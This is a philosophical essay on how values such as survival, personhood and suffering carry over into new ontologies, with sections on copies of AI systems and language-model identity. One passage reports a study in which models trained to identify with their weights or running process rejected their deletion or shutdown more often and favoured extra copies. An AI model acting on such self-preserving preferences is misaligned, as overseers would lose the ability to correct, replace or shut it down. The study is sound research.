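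1. Strict identity: the outcome is worth 1 if exactly one successor is continuous enough to count as her, and otherwise 0.
2. Best successor: the outcome is worth her highest degree of continuity with any successor.
3. Sum over successors: the outcome is worth the total of her degrees of continuity with all of them.

On an ordinary night, she goes to sleep and one fully continuous successor wakes up, so all three rules give 1. If she dies in the night, they all give 0. If surgeons divide her brain as in Parfit's example and both halves survive, she has two successors, each with a continuity of 1. The outcome is then worth 0 under the strict identity rule, 1 under the best successor rule and 2 under the sum rule.

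The choice of rule could matter a great deal to her. Suppose she is dying and the surgeons offer three operations.

- Repair has a 0.8 chance of saving her whole brain. If it fails, she dies.
- In a safe division, one half of her brain is certain to survive in a new body, and the other half has a 0.5 chance.
- In a risky division, there is a 0.85 chance that both halves survive. Otherwise neither does.

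| Operation | Strict identity | Best successor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Safe division | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Risky division | 0 | 0.85 | 1.7 |

Repair ranks highest under the strict rule, the safe division under the best-successor rule, and the risky division under the sum. Three friends who had always agreed about the value of survival could therefore each want a different option in this hospital.

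A more formal definition of translation doesn't settle how to value two successors. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines one kind of translation as a linear function from descriptions in one ontology to descriptions in another. A linear function multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose the new features are L, which is 1 if the person with the left half of the brain wakes up, and R, which is 1 if the person with the right half does. The patient survives if only the person with the left half wakes up, so L must have a weight of 1, and R must too for the same reason. When both wake up, the result is 2. The sum rule therefore follows from requiring the translation to be linear, but nobody has offered a reason to think that two successors are twice as good as one.

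We can avoid this by adding a third feature, B, which is 1 only if both people wake up. Then

survival = L + R − kB.

This is the strict rule if k is 2, the best-successor rule if k is 1, and the sum if k is 0. In ordinary life B is always 0, so our ordinary judgements about survival fit any value of k. Parfit's argument that a second success can't be a failure counts against a k of 2, but we would need another argument to choose among the remaining values.

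### Votes for copies

Surgeons can't divide a brain like this, but engineers can copy a program in seconds. If some programs were persons, the number of successors someone has would become an ordinary political question. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) discusses how many votes a hypothetical system should get if it has a mind like a human's and can divide and merge at will. If every copy gets a vote, the system can divide just before an election. For example, if a proposal is going to lose by 60 votes to 40, a supporter who can divide could make 21 copies of herself and win by 61 to 60. If all the copies share one vote, those who want to go on living separately have almost no say. They could regain a full vote by merging, but for a copy with a life of its own this might be like dying.

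The rule we choose for survival doesn't settle how many votes there should be after a person divides. Under strict identity, division is worth 0 to the original person because she no longer exists, but "one person, one vote" gives the two new people two votes. So a woman could think that dividing is as bad as death and also that it doubles her side's vote. If we translated only the concept of a person and left "one person, one vote" as it was, we would get a rule that hardly anybody wants.

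People can already create voters by having children. This rarely worries anyone, because children take about eighteen years to reach voting age and then often disagree with their parents. "One person, one vote" works partly because of these facts, and nobody needed to write them into the rule. To restate the rule for people who can be copied, we might give each copy a vote only after it has lived independently for some years. Making copies just before an election would then add no votes, but the copies would be unable to vote during those years.

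In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that on John Rawls's political conception of a person, an AI could be a person without being sentient. It would need a sense of justice and a conception of what is worth pursuing, and they don't think current systems have either. They also argue that such an AI shouldn't receive human rights unchanged, partly because its identity over time and the conditions for its continued existence would be so different from ours. They would keep the concept of a person and rethink what persons owe one another.

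### What to count in a language model

Before we can count copies of a language model, we have to decide what a copy is. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review several things that might have a mind, if any of them does.

- The model is the abstract function defined by the program's architecture and its weights, the numbers it acquired in training.
- A physical instance is a particular piece of hardware running the model.
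- A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
- A thread is the sequence of virtual instances in a conversation, even if the company switches models partway through.
- A persona is a stable character, such as the helpful assistant.

The model never changes during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across conversations that it is hard to attribute one set of beliefs and desires to it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because three replies in one conversation may come from servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server may handle many conversations at once. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that if such entities were conscious, one popular model could involve a huge number of beings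 that matter morally, perhaps one for every active conversation.

Birch has argued that nothing in the system lasts through a conversation. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and in his view only the transcript and the similarity of the weights link one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the links are much richer, because at each step the model also draws on stored results of its earlier processing. In Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading systems, the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Some links seem to carry plans. When researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the model had written the first word of the line.

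If the company switches to a different model halfway through the line, the new model has to rebuild everything from the transcript and may choose another rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation probably contains two minds in succession. Their reasoning resembles Parfit's about people, since they look for psychological connections and ask whether there are enough. They also think we should take personas seriously, because a user can sometimes make a virtual instance behave as if it had suddenly become someone else, while the assistant's character recurs in millions of conversations.

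*This Is So Claude!* (2026) observes that ordinary users who feel they can recognise Claude do so without answering any of these questions, just as a reader can recognise a novelist's style without caring which printed copy she is holding. This is a good reason to use the character to predict what an assistant will do, but a weaker reason to think that the character is what could be harmed. If something in the system can suffer, the suffering presumably happens in a particular process at a particular time, so we should count running instances. To prevent a harmful answer from recurring, we should look at the weights, because every future conversation depends on them. So there may be no single thing to count for every purpose.

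Engineers can also influence what a model treats as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to. In different versions, "I" meant the model's weights, its running process, its family of related models, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues explained what would count as the same self and what would end it, but they contained no wishes or value judgements. Hao and Ho then asked the models whether they approved of plans to end one of these things. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than models without this training. Those trained to identify with the running process rejected ending that process 52 points more often.

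The researchers also asked models about a scenario in which engineers would shut down the current system and give its work to an identical one. Models that identified with their weights approved in 74 per cent of their answers, but in only 18 per cent if the replacement was unrelated. Models that identified with the running process approved of the identical replacement 11 per cent of the time. The weights group also approved of making an extra copy of themselves, with no practical benefit, 53 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for untrained models. So they accepted being replaced by a copy, as the best-successor rule recommends, but also favoured extra copies more than untrained models did, as we would expect from the sum rule.

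These were forced choices in imaginary scenarios, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. They don't claim that the models have selves. But the study suggests that the choice between translations has practical consequences, and that engineers can make that choice for a model by training it on 1,200 short dialogues, without anyone arguing for the translation they chose.

### Keeping the old role

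On one view, a translation is right if the new thing does what we thought the old thing did. In 1970 David Lewis proposed a way to define theoretical terms along these lines. We collect everything people believe about a thing and replace its name with a blank. The term refers to whatever fills the blank, or comes close enough if nothing fills it perfectly. He later compared this to a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to commit a murder, and describes what each did. If we learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did those things, we know who X, Y and Z are.

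The method works well for heat, because almost everything people believed about heat is true of the motion of molecules. For survival, the list might include three beliefs: at most one future person can be me; whether someone is me doesn't depend on what happens to anybody else; and if someone will have my brain, my memories and my plans, she will be me. These are all true together in ordinary life, but they can't be when a brain divides, so each translation keeps some and drops others. The strict rule keeps the first belief but drops the second, because it makes my survival depend on what happens in another operating theatre. Which translation comes closest to the old concept depends on which beliefs matter most, and Lewis's method of looking for the best fit doesn't specify how much each belief should count.

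Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, applies a similar idea to values. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* sets out his principle that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that it was only moving particles. They could despair that the universe contains no real warmth, or they could conclude that warmth is moving particles and go on valuing it. Yudkowsky recommends the second response. He thinks that saying "there is really no such thing as heat" amounts to advising people to stop caring about it, even though it sounds like a description.

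The principle is only a default, and he allows that some rescues are complicated. If people had valued the heat of a fire and the heat of a chilli pepper as one thing, they would have to decide what to do when they learned that the two have little in common. Kammerer and Birch think we are in this situation with "conscious".

Sometimes it is better to go back to what we cared about before we had the theory. Someone who believed in caloric fluid might have built a moral theory about its value. When she learns that caloric doesn't exist, she should return to the feeling of warmth she had before she adopted the theory, rather than value the most similar fluid. Frankish applies the same reasoning to pain when he says that we objected to it before we had any theory of it. A critic like Balog will answer that the feeling of pain isn't a theory added later, so there is no earlier point to return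 to.

Arbital also suggests asking what you would value if you had always known the truth. This test works well for warmth, because a child who learned about particles at school would still enjoy a fire. It is less helpful for survival. People who grew up in a world where brains often divided would presumably care less about having a single successor. But they might also have different marriages, careers and friendships, and their values would have developed to suit those. We would learn what those people want, and it isn't obvious that we should want the same.

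### Usefulness and changing the subject

Rudolf Carnap was less concerned with fidelity to the old concept. In 1950 he described explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple, but it can differ a good deal if that makes it more fruitful. For example, people used to call whales fish in everyday speech. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept of fish that excludes whales, because they can state many more general truths about the animals that remain.

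In science, a fruitful concept is roughly one that helps us state laws, but it is less clear what makes a moral concept fruitful. Suppose a hospital defines pain as the number of times a patient asks for painkillers. The definition is simple and exact, and it may be useful for planning the pharmacy's orders. But it gives a score of zero to the paralysed patient in state C. To explain why the definition is bad, we have to say that its purpose was to find people who need help, and that he is one of them. So we can use Carnap's standard only after we have decided what the concept is for, and people who disagree about pain and survival often disagree about what those concepts are for.

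P. F. Strawson made a more general objection in 1963. He argued that if a philosopher is puzzled by an ordinary concept, replacing it with a scientific one changes the subject and leaves the puzzle unsolved. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. The patient choosing between three operations has a similar complaint, because she asks whether she will still be alive next week and the surgeons give her a table of degrees of continuity.

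Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, handy for a hundred purposes, but that some jobs need a finer instrument. His reply is fair if both sides want to do the same job. More recently, philosophers working on conceptual engineering, the deliberate improvement of concepts, have tried to say when this is so. One common answer is that the subject stays the same if the new concept serves the function that made the old one worth having. Sally Haslanger has argued along these lines that when we study concepts such as gender and race, we should ask what we want them for.

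When legislators changed marriage law to allow two women to marry, some opponents said that this changed the meaning of the word "marriage". Perhaps it did, but the new law still dealt with the same concerns, because it gave the couple the recognition, inheritance rights and shared responsibilities that they wanted and other couples already had. We could restate the rule about votes in a similar way, by saying what votes are for and then checking whether a new rule about copies gives everyone a fair say.

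The answer works less well for things that people don't value for their function. Someone who dreads tonight's pain isn't using the concept of "me" for its function. If a surgeon tells her that a successor with a continuity of 1 will be in pain, she may ask whether that will be her. Reductionists think she already has all the information there is. They may be right, but then they should tell her that her question has no further answer, instead of offering the number as the answer.

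### Endorsement on reflection

Perhaps the right translation is the one we would accept after thinking carefully about all the facts. This standard has an advantage over the others because it leaves the decision to the people who hold the values. But someone might be equally happy with any of several translations once she had adopted it.

Arbital compares an agent that is confused about warmth and wants to sort out its values with two others. One has stopped caring about warmth and doesn't want to start again. The other values warmth as the motion of particles and wants to go on doing so. Both of these agents are consistent, so a wish to be consistent gives the confused agent no reason to become one rather than the other. Yudkowsky appeals instead to what seems sensible to the agent while it is still confused, and he expects most people in that position to want to keep the value.

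In one scenario in Hao and Ho's study, each language model could change the mixture of self-conceptions in its successor's training data. Models gave more weight to their own in 67 to 88 per cent of answers, depending on which self-conception they had received. The researchers had installed all of these conceptions in the same way, so the extra weight a model gave its own is no evidence that it is the right one. The same caution applies to people. Parfit found his new view of survival liberating, which shows that a person can live with it, but a monk who had come to fear death more might report just as sincerely that he now saw things clearly.

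It seems better to ask people before they adopt a translation, and to show them what each one would commit them to. Someone who liked the sum rule might change her mind on learning that it makes a thousand copies of her worth a thousand times as much as one. Someone who liked the strict rule might give it up after hearing about the surgeon who saves a patient's life by removing half of his brain. This would rule out some translations, but thoughtful people could still disagree about the rest. If so, there might be no single correct way to restate the value, and each person would have to choose.

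### Values that need no translation

A more optimistic view is that our deepest values are never at risk, because people basically want to feel loved, safe and competent, and they build their picture of the world to help them get these feelings. On this view, a new picture may change how they pursue the feelings, but they will still want them. This fits the experience of many people who lost their belief in God or in the soul and found, after a difficult year or two, that they still loved the same people and feared the same things.

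But the view makes our values too much like the goal of an agent that cares only about its reward signal. If a father wanted only to feel that his son was safe, a drug that produced the feeling would satisfy him as well as a seat belt. He wants his son to be safe, so he will need some way to identify his son in any ontology he adopts. A strong illusionist would add that if our deepest values are about phenomenal feelings, they are the first that need translating.

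Many values may still need less translation than they seem to. The dying patient may want to live so that she can see her daughter grow up, finish a book and walk by the sea again. If she chooses the safe division, at least one woman will wake up who remembers the daughter, loves her and can finish the book. The patient can care about both of these things without deciding whether that woman will be her. If she wants someone with her memories to enjoy the walk by the sea, she can have that too. But if she wants to enjoy it herself, the three rules give three different answers, and she has to decide how much of that wish depended on there being only one of her.

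## Can one vocabulary serve prediction and another serve value?

People who learn at school that their bodies consist of atoms rarely translate their values into physics. They go on thinking about mothers, debts and headaches as before, and consult the science when they need it, for example to find out whether two medicines are safe together. Some writers on ontological crises have noticed that this is a clever approach. A woman can use everything chemists know about aspirin without deciding which movements of particles make up a headache, or which particles make up her. So perhaps nobody needs a translation like de Blanc's, and we could keep one vocabulary for predicting what will happen and another for deciding whether it is good.

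Engineers could try to build an artificial agent in the same way. The agent could adopt any model of the world that helped it predict, but it could assign value only in terms of its original ontology. Its programmers would not have to worry that a better theory of physics might change its goals.

An agent that could value things only in its original terms would also keep its mistakes. Suppose a widower leaves food on his wife's grave every evening because he doesn't want her ghost to go hungry, and takes an empty plate in the morning as a sign that she has eaten. Then he sets up a camera and sees a fox eating the food. If he could value things only in his original terms, he would have to go on treating an empty plate as a sign that his wife had been fed. A real widower would probably stop, or carry on for some other reason, and in either case he would have let his new picture of the world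 affect his values.

### Sellars's two images

In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, Wilfrid Sellars describes two pictures of human beings in the world. The manifest image is the framework in which people first became aware of themselves as people, and it contains persons, tables, colours and duties. In the scientific image, we explain how perceptible things behave by postulating things that nobody can perceive. The manifest image includes careful study of correlations between observable things, as when a doctor records that smokers cough more than other people. She moves to the scientific image when she explains the cough by what certain molecules do to the lungs.

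Sellars compared the philosopher's task to stereoscopic vision, in which two views of a landscape fuse into one. But he thought that scientists have the last word on what exists when the aim is to describe and explain, so he had to find a place for thoughts, sensations and persons. He treated each of them differently.

He found thoughts the easiest case. Suppose you follow a foreign chess match by telegraph. You can know that White has moved a pawn without knowing what the pawn looks like, because a pawn is whatever plays the pawn's role in the game. If we also define thoughts by their roles, a thought could be a process in the brain.

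Sensations are harder, because we think of them in terms of their qualities. You can divide an expanse of red indefinitely and each part will still be an expanse of red, but if you divide a group of neurons, you eventually reach single neurons. Sellars concluded that a sensation of red can't be a state of a group of neurons as scientists now describe them. He suggested that a future physics which did not treat particles as basic might have room for such qualities. An illusionist can answer that the brain may represent a wall as evenly red without containing anything evenly red, just as the words "evenly red" can describe the wall despite the gaps between their letters. Sellars and the illusionist disagree about what belongs in the descriptive picture, and Sellars did not think he could leave sensations to a separate vocabulary of value.

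### Persons and shared intentions

Sellars did think something like this about persons. In his view, when we call someone a person we partly describe her, but we also think of her and ourselves as members of one community, with rights and duties towards each other. A community's basic principles are intentions its members share, of the form "We shall do A in circumstances C." Someone who thinks "We shall keep our promises" is rehearsing an intention, not predicting that people will keep their promises.

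So we have to join the language of intentions to the scientific image, by describing in scientific terms what we intend to do and when, but we don't have to add persons as further objects alongside the cells. For example, hospital staff might think, "We shall give morphine when signals of this kind reach this level." Sellars adds that a shared intention is more than a private intention that everybody happens to have, so ten strangers who each intend to catch the 8.15 train don't share an intention in his sense. But a person shares a community's intention only if it also affects what she herself intends to do.

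This is an attractive account of "person", which Locke called a forensic term. It explains how a judge can need the concept when a neurologist doesn't, without implying that the neurologist has missed something. It works less well for creatures that can't share our intentions. The widest community Sellars describes includes only those with whom we can have meaningful discourse, which leaves out babies and trout. We can still intend to protect a trout, but presumably our reason has to do with what happens to it. To find out whether something bad is happening to it, we have to go back to the descriptive picture, where Sellars left sensation as an unsolved problem.

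Another objection is that Sellars makes the two images look more separable than they are. In *Ontology and the Completeness of Sellars's Two Images*, deVries (2012) points out that scientists design experiments, check data, credit colleagues for ideas and blame them for misconduct. They can't do any of this without thinking of one another as persons who must meet certain standards. He also distinguishes describing an intention from expressing one. Anyone can report that a surgeon intends to put her mistake right, but only the surgeon can express that intention by saying "I will put it right." DeVries concludes that any framework in which people can do science already contains persons.

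Sellars had a partial answer, which he took from Kant. An impersonal account can mention that certain physical systems use the concept of a person, without itself using the concept. DeVries replies that somebody still has to write the account. This is true, but the account doesn't have to mention its writer, and deVries accepts that most finished scientific theories don't mention persons. His argument has more force against the idea that people could stop using the vocabulary of persons once their science was good enough. They would still have to decide what to investigate and whom to believe. DeVries uses the term "practical ontology" for the things we are committed to when we deliberate and act, and he sees no reason to think that future science will change it much.

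### Dennett's stances

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes a less metaphysical way to keep several vocabularies, using the example of predicting a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, you work out what its circuits will do from their present state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, you follow its program and assume that nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, you suppose that it has certain information and wants to win, then work out the most rational move. An opponent will usually need the intentional stance, a programmer the design stance and a repairman the physical stance. Dennett thinks we can switch between them without inconsistency because the choice is practical, so a player who refuses to adopt the intentional stance will probably lose but isn't making a factual error.

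The vocabularies may even answer different questions. Hornsby (2000) recalls in *Personal and Sub-Personal* that Dennett distinguished the personal level from the subpersonal one in 1969. Dennett found the idea in Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought philosophers tended to answer questions about persons by talking about internal machinery. For example, describing your tear ducts would not answer a friend who asks why you are crying.

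However, Dennett's three stances are all ways of predicting. In *Conditions of Personhood*, he describes loggers in Maine who say that pines don't like to get their feet wet, and that if you trick an apple tree into thinking it is spring by lighting a small fire under its branches in late autumn, it will blossom. So the intentional stance works on an apple tree, within very narrow limits, but nobody thinks it is wrong to deceive one. This is why Theriault and Young argue that the intentional stance can't account for moral concern without something like the phenomenal stance.

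Dennett's account of persons also requires more than the intentional stance. He thinks that our treating something as a person is partly what makes it one, and that it must be able to treat others in a similar way. He considers whether "person" is only an honorific. He suggests that chic people are simply those who can get other chic people to consider them chic, and that being a person is certainly something like that. If it were nothing more, he thinks we might have to reconsider how important we consider it. Anyone who wants a vocabulary of value that owes nothing to description runs a serious risk of reducing "person" to an honorific. Slave-owners who refused to treat certain people as persons would then have made no mistake about the facts, and their critics could not support their case by pointing to what those people felt, wanted and understood.

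In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik says he thinks the physical stance is more accurate and impartial, but that nobody can appreciate how awful torture is without imagining being the victim. So he recommends moving between the two perspectives and using each to correct the other until our judgements fit together. This seems wiser than keeping them apart, but it means accepting that changes in one may disturb the other.

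### Two truths and a chariot

Buddhist philosophers developed a two-vocabulary view, the doctrine of the two truths, many centuries before Sellars. Mark Siderits, a contemporary philosopher who defends a version of it, says roughly that a statement is conventionally true if common sense accepts it and people who rely on it succeed in what they do. A statement is ultimately true, on his account, if it corresponds to the facts and doesn't assume the existence of anything we have merely put together in thought.

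The classic illustration comes from *The Questions of King Milinda*, a dialogue about two thousand years old. A monk introduces himself as Nāgasena but says that this is only a name and refers to no person. The king objects that in that case nobody wears the monk's robes or meditates, and killing him would not be murder. Nāgasena asks how the king travelled there, and the king says he came by chariot. Nāgasena then asks whether the chariot is the pole, the axle or the wheels, all of the parts together, or something apart from them. The king says no each time. He concedes that "chariot" is a convenient name we use because of the parts, and Nāgasena says that his own name is used in the same way because of his body, feelings and perceptions. It is conventionally true that the king came by chariot, but a list of what ultimately exists would not include a chariot.

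The king gives in rather easily, since he could have replied, as a reductionist would, that a chariot is its parts when properly assembled. Parfit takes this view of persons in his interview with Cogito. He imagines beings who are like us but lack the concept of a person. They think about bodies and the sequences of thoughts and experiences that depend on them. Instead of "I am angry", they might think "Anger has arisen here", as the writer Paul Breer recommends. Parfit thinks their scheme would be no worse than ours, but he doesn't conclude that there are no persons, because two different schemes can both make true claims. He suggests that Buddhists who deny that persons exist may mean that nothing has the all-or-nothing identity people attribute to themselves. He would rather say that persons exist but lack that kind of identity.

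Nāgasena also uses the conventional vocabulary to keep responsibility. A man accused of stealing mangoes might argue that the ones he took aren't the ones the owner planted. The king agrees that the thief deserves punishment anyway, because the fruit he took grew from the ones the owner planted. In the same way, Nāgasena thinks, a later being grows out of an earlier one and is still responsible for what the earlier one did.

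### Suffering without an owner

Śāntideva, an Indian Buddhist, used these ideas to argue for altruism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he lived in the late seventh to mid-eighth century. His poem the *Bodhicaryāvatāra* is about the path of the bodhisattva, someone who seeks awakening to free all beings from suffering.

In the eighth chapter of the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, Śāntideva argues with an egoist who says he needn't protect other people because their pain doesn't hurt him. Śāntideva answers that the egoist's own future pain doesn't hurt him now either, yet he takes precautions against it. The egoist may reply that he will be the one who feels it. In the translation on the Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.98* page, Śāntideva calls this a vain imagining, because the person who dies isn't the person who is reborn. The egoist may also say that each pain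 is the business of whoever has it. Śāntideva replies that the hand protects the foot even though the foot's pain doesn't belong to the hand.

The main argument follows in verses 101 to 103, and we can set it out like this.

1. A series, such as a stream of consciousness, and a collection, such as an army, are not real in their own right.
2. A person is only a series and a collection, so nobody owns any suffering.
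3. If suffering has no owner, we can't divide it into mine and yours.
4. Suffering is something to prevent, just because it is painful.
5. So we should prevent all of it or none of it, and if none, then not even our own.

In the Tsadra Foundation's translation of the middle verse, Śāntideva asks, "What use is there in drawing boundaries?"

The third step is too quick. Two fires on land that nobody owns are still two fires, and one may be closer to the village. Similarly, the neurologist can distinguish ownerless pains by the bodies they depend on and by their causal links with earlier states. An egoist who accepts that he has no lasting self could say that he cares about the pains linked in certain ways to his present thoughts. Śāntideva can fairly ask why those links should matter so much, but this question challenges the egoist without proving him wrong.

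Śāntideva supports the fourth step by appealing to what beings want. On the Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.103* page, an objector asks why anyone should avoid sorrow, and the answer is that all beings agree on wanting to avoid it. Śāntideva makes this appeal after removing the owners of suffering from his picture of the world. He may be entitled to do so if he is speaking conventionally, but then he is also speaking of beings who own their pains.

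Philosophers disagree about how to read the passage. Garfield, Jenkins and Priest (2014) discuss three interpretations and warn that Siderits would disagree with much of what they say. Other scholars doubt that Śāntideva meant to prove anything. The verses come from a chapter on meditation, so perhaps he wanted readers to practise seeing other people's pain as they see their own.

### Siderits and Williams

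Siderits reads the argument as reductionist, with persons belonging only to conventional truth but pain and its badness belonging to ultimate truth. On this reading, your only good reason to prevent your own pain is that pain is bad, which is equally a reason to prevent a stranger's.

Siderits can also explain why people should usually look after themselves. You can brush your own teeth much more easily than those of someone in another town. If each stream of states takes special care of its own later stages, there will be less toothache overall, so it is useful for people to think of themselves as persons. When this habit leads them to ignore pain they could easily prevent elsewhere, they should remember that its usefulness was the only reason for it. This reverses the original proposal, since the basic value judgement now belongs to the sparer, more accurate vocabulary, and the everyday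 vocabulary is a tool for acting on it. Unlike the other versions, his also gives a rule for when to use each vocabulary.

Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism, replies that pain without a subject makes no sense, because a pain is always somebody's, just as a limp is. He also thinks Śāntideva's argument undermines the way of life it is meant to support, because a bodhisattva is supposed to help suffering beings and the argument leaves none to help. He called the closing part of his book "How Śāntideva destroyed the bodhisattva path".

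Śāntideva could drop the claim that pains have no subjects and say instead that no subject lasts. Tomorrow's pain would then belong to somebody, but not to the person who takes precautions today, and the egoist would still have to explain why he protects tomorrow's subject and not his neighbour. This version survives Williams's objection, but it depends on verse 98 rather than on verse 102, which says that suffering has no owner. A reductionist will also point out that if tomorrow's subject has your memories and plans, it is you in the ordinary sense of "you".

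Śāntideva's own school, Madhyamaka, raises a further difficulty. Its members held that nothing exists independently of other things, so pains are no more ultimately real than persons. There is then ultimately no suffering to prevent, and the suffering we speak of conventionally has owners. Siderits's reading avoids this by treating pains as more basic than persons, as some earlier Buddhist schools did. This position is coherent, but a strong illusionist will reject it, at least if the pains are supposed to be phenomenal.

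Even if the argument about persons succeeds, it may have no moral consequences. Susan Wolf objected to Parfit that reductionism about persons doesn't imply anything about how we should live, and Harris (2018) applies her objection to Śāntideva. Harris thinks it probably works against Parfit, but that Buddhists can answer it with their claims about impermanence and suffering. If lives built around a self are full of suffering because nothing they depend on will last, we have a practical reason to stop living that way. But that claim about suffering is a further claim about human life, which doesn't follow from the chariot argument.

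Schmidthausen asks where the wish to help comes from. We might expect someone who realises that nothing is really hers to let go of things and stop acting out of attachment. It is harder to see why she would start working for others unless she was already inclined to. Perhaps the insight only removes an obstacle to the compassion she already had. The doctrine doesn't reliably remove that obstacle, though, since the Tibetan monastics feared death more than other groups did.

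### The rule that joins the vocabularies

Whenever a prediction guides a choice, someone has to connect the vocabulary of prediction to the vocabulary of value. Suppose a fish farm can kill trout in one of two ways. A trout put on ice lies almost still, but its brain processes signals of damage for ten minutes. If the trout is given an electric shock, those signals stop within a second, but its body jerks for thirty seconds. (The figures are made up.) The manager wants to cause as little suffering as possible. A neurologist can tell her exactly what will happen in every cell, but she also needs to know which of those events count as suffering.

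Let Pr(s | a) be the probability that action a leads to physical state s, which the descriptive model supplies. Let v be the manager's scale of values, on which each second of suffering is worth −1. Her scale applies to everyday descriptions such as "the fish suffers for a minute", not to lists of signals. So she needs a bridge, b, which assigns an everyday description to each physical state. The value of an action is then

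V(a) = Σₛ Pr(s | a) × v(b(s)).

If she judges by movement, the shock scores −30 and the ice about 0, so she chooses the ice. If she judges by the signals, the ice scores −600 and the shock −1, so she chooses the shock. Her perfect predictions and her value are the same in both cases, and only the bridge differs.

Defenders of two vocabularies can reply that human perception and response already connect them. Physical events affect our eyes and ears, we form a picture that contains people and animals in pain, and we respond to the picture. Together, these processes can give us a value judgement about any physical situation we can perceive, without a written rule. This explains why most people don't have an ontological crisis in daily life. But we don't accept every judgement we reach this way. A conjuror's assistant isn't hurt when she seems to be sawn in half, and a paralysed patient may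 be in agony while looking peaceful. To correct such mistakes, we need some idea of what our perceptions of suffering are supposed to track.

Tomasik compares our everyday concepts of our own minds to the folder icons on a computer screen. Dragging a folder into the bin makes sense even though there is no little folder inside the machine. Programmers wrote the code that connects each icon to stored data, which determines what you will delete, but nobody wrote code that connects "suffering" to brain states. Evolution and upbringing have given most of us roughly the same connections for familiar cases, but not for cases like the trout.

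The manager also cannot settle the matter by consulting a dictionary. Learning that his sensation counts as pain gives Parfit's seasick traveller no further reason to stay at home. If that is right, the word "suffering" gives the manager no further reason either, and a rule linking physical states to "suffering" is itself a moral judgement about those states.

People who keep two vocabularies must therefore still translate values, but they can do it in small pieces. The manager needs a rule for trout on ice, and she needn't decide today about copied programs or divided brains. She can concentrate on cases where she has good evidence and people mostly agree. However, rules made for different purposes may conflict. If the farm counts signals in the brain while the local hospital counts only what patients can report, the same kind of signal will count as suffering in a trout but not in an anaesthetised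 man, and someone may reasonably ask why.

### Dropping both concepts together

Philosophers usually give up either personal identity or consciousness and rely on the other. Śāntideva, as Siderits reads him, stops relying on persons and says pain is bad wherever it occurs. Parfit also gave more weight to experiences when he came to think the boundaries between lives were less deep. Someone who has given up phenomenal consciousness can't appeal to experiences in this way if experiences have to feel like something.

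Those who give up sentience tend to turn to agents and what they want. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing is good or bad for it, though he thinks philosophers have neglected the question of whether autonomy requires consciousness. We normally think an autonomous being governs its own life, which means making plans and carrying them out over time. Desires are also usually about the future. If a woman wants to finish a boat, then to say that *she* got what she wanted, we have to treat the woman who launches it as the same person who began it. So each view's fallback seems to use the concept that the other view removes.

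The problem is worst for people who eliminate both concepts. Someone who only reduces them can say that experiences are functional states of the brain and that agents are bodies with psychologically connected states, and so keep both fallbacks. An eliminativist can use only what is left in the neurologist's account, which is states that vary by degree and the relations between them.

The simplest approach is to add up aversions without asking whose they are or how they feel. But a laboratory might grow a small piece of brain tissue in a dish, connected to nothing else, that goes through the same pattern of activity as the tissue that registers a broken wrist. If the aversion is bad on its own, then something bad is happening in the dish, which few people would believe. They might say that nobody is there, or that nothing is being felt, but someone who has dropped personal identity and consciousness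 can't give either answer.

She can say that the relations are missing. On Frankish's account, pain is bad because of what it does to the rest of the mind, and the tissue in the dish has no attention to seize and no thoughts to disturb. Suppose we measure the strength of an aversion by a, and the share of the system's other activity that it disrupts by d, from 0 to 1. Its badness is then

B = a × d.

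If a is 10 in both cases, the tissue in the dish scores 0 because d is 0. The patient with the broken wrist scores 9 if her pain disrupts nine tenths of what her brain would otherwise do. The formula has no term for a feeling or for a person who lasts from one day to the next.

But a computer that controls a city's traffic lights could register congestion as a penalty, work to reduce it, and drop every other task during a bad jam. Its d would then be 1, so the jam would be worse than the broken wrist unless we had some reason to give the computer a low a. If we measured the amount of activity disrupted instead of the share, the patient would count for far more than the computer because much more happens in a brain. But a large enough traffic system would eventually count for more than the patient. We could also count only certain kinds of activity, such as remembering, planning and caring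 about others. That gives more sensible answers, but we need a reason to choose those kinds, and the obvious one is that they make up the life of someone who can suffer.

This isn't a special problem for an eliminativist, since people who keep the old concepts can't say much about why feeling matters either, and most of them would find the question odd. Consistently with the descriptive model, she can care for its own sake about a dense web of states in which one thwarts the rest. If she came to the view from ordinary compassion, she will probably give morphine to the same patients as everyone else. But the model doesn't determine which kinds she should value or how much weight to give them. When somebody asks why the patient's web matters more than the city's, she will have to check whether she is still picturing a woman whose wrist hurts.
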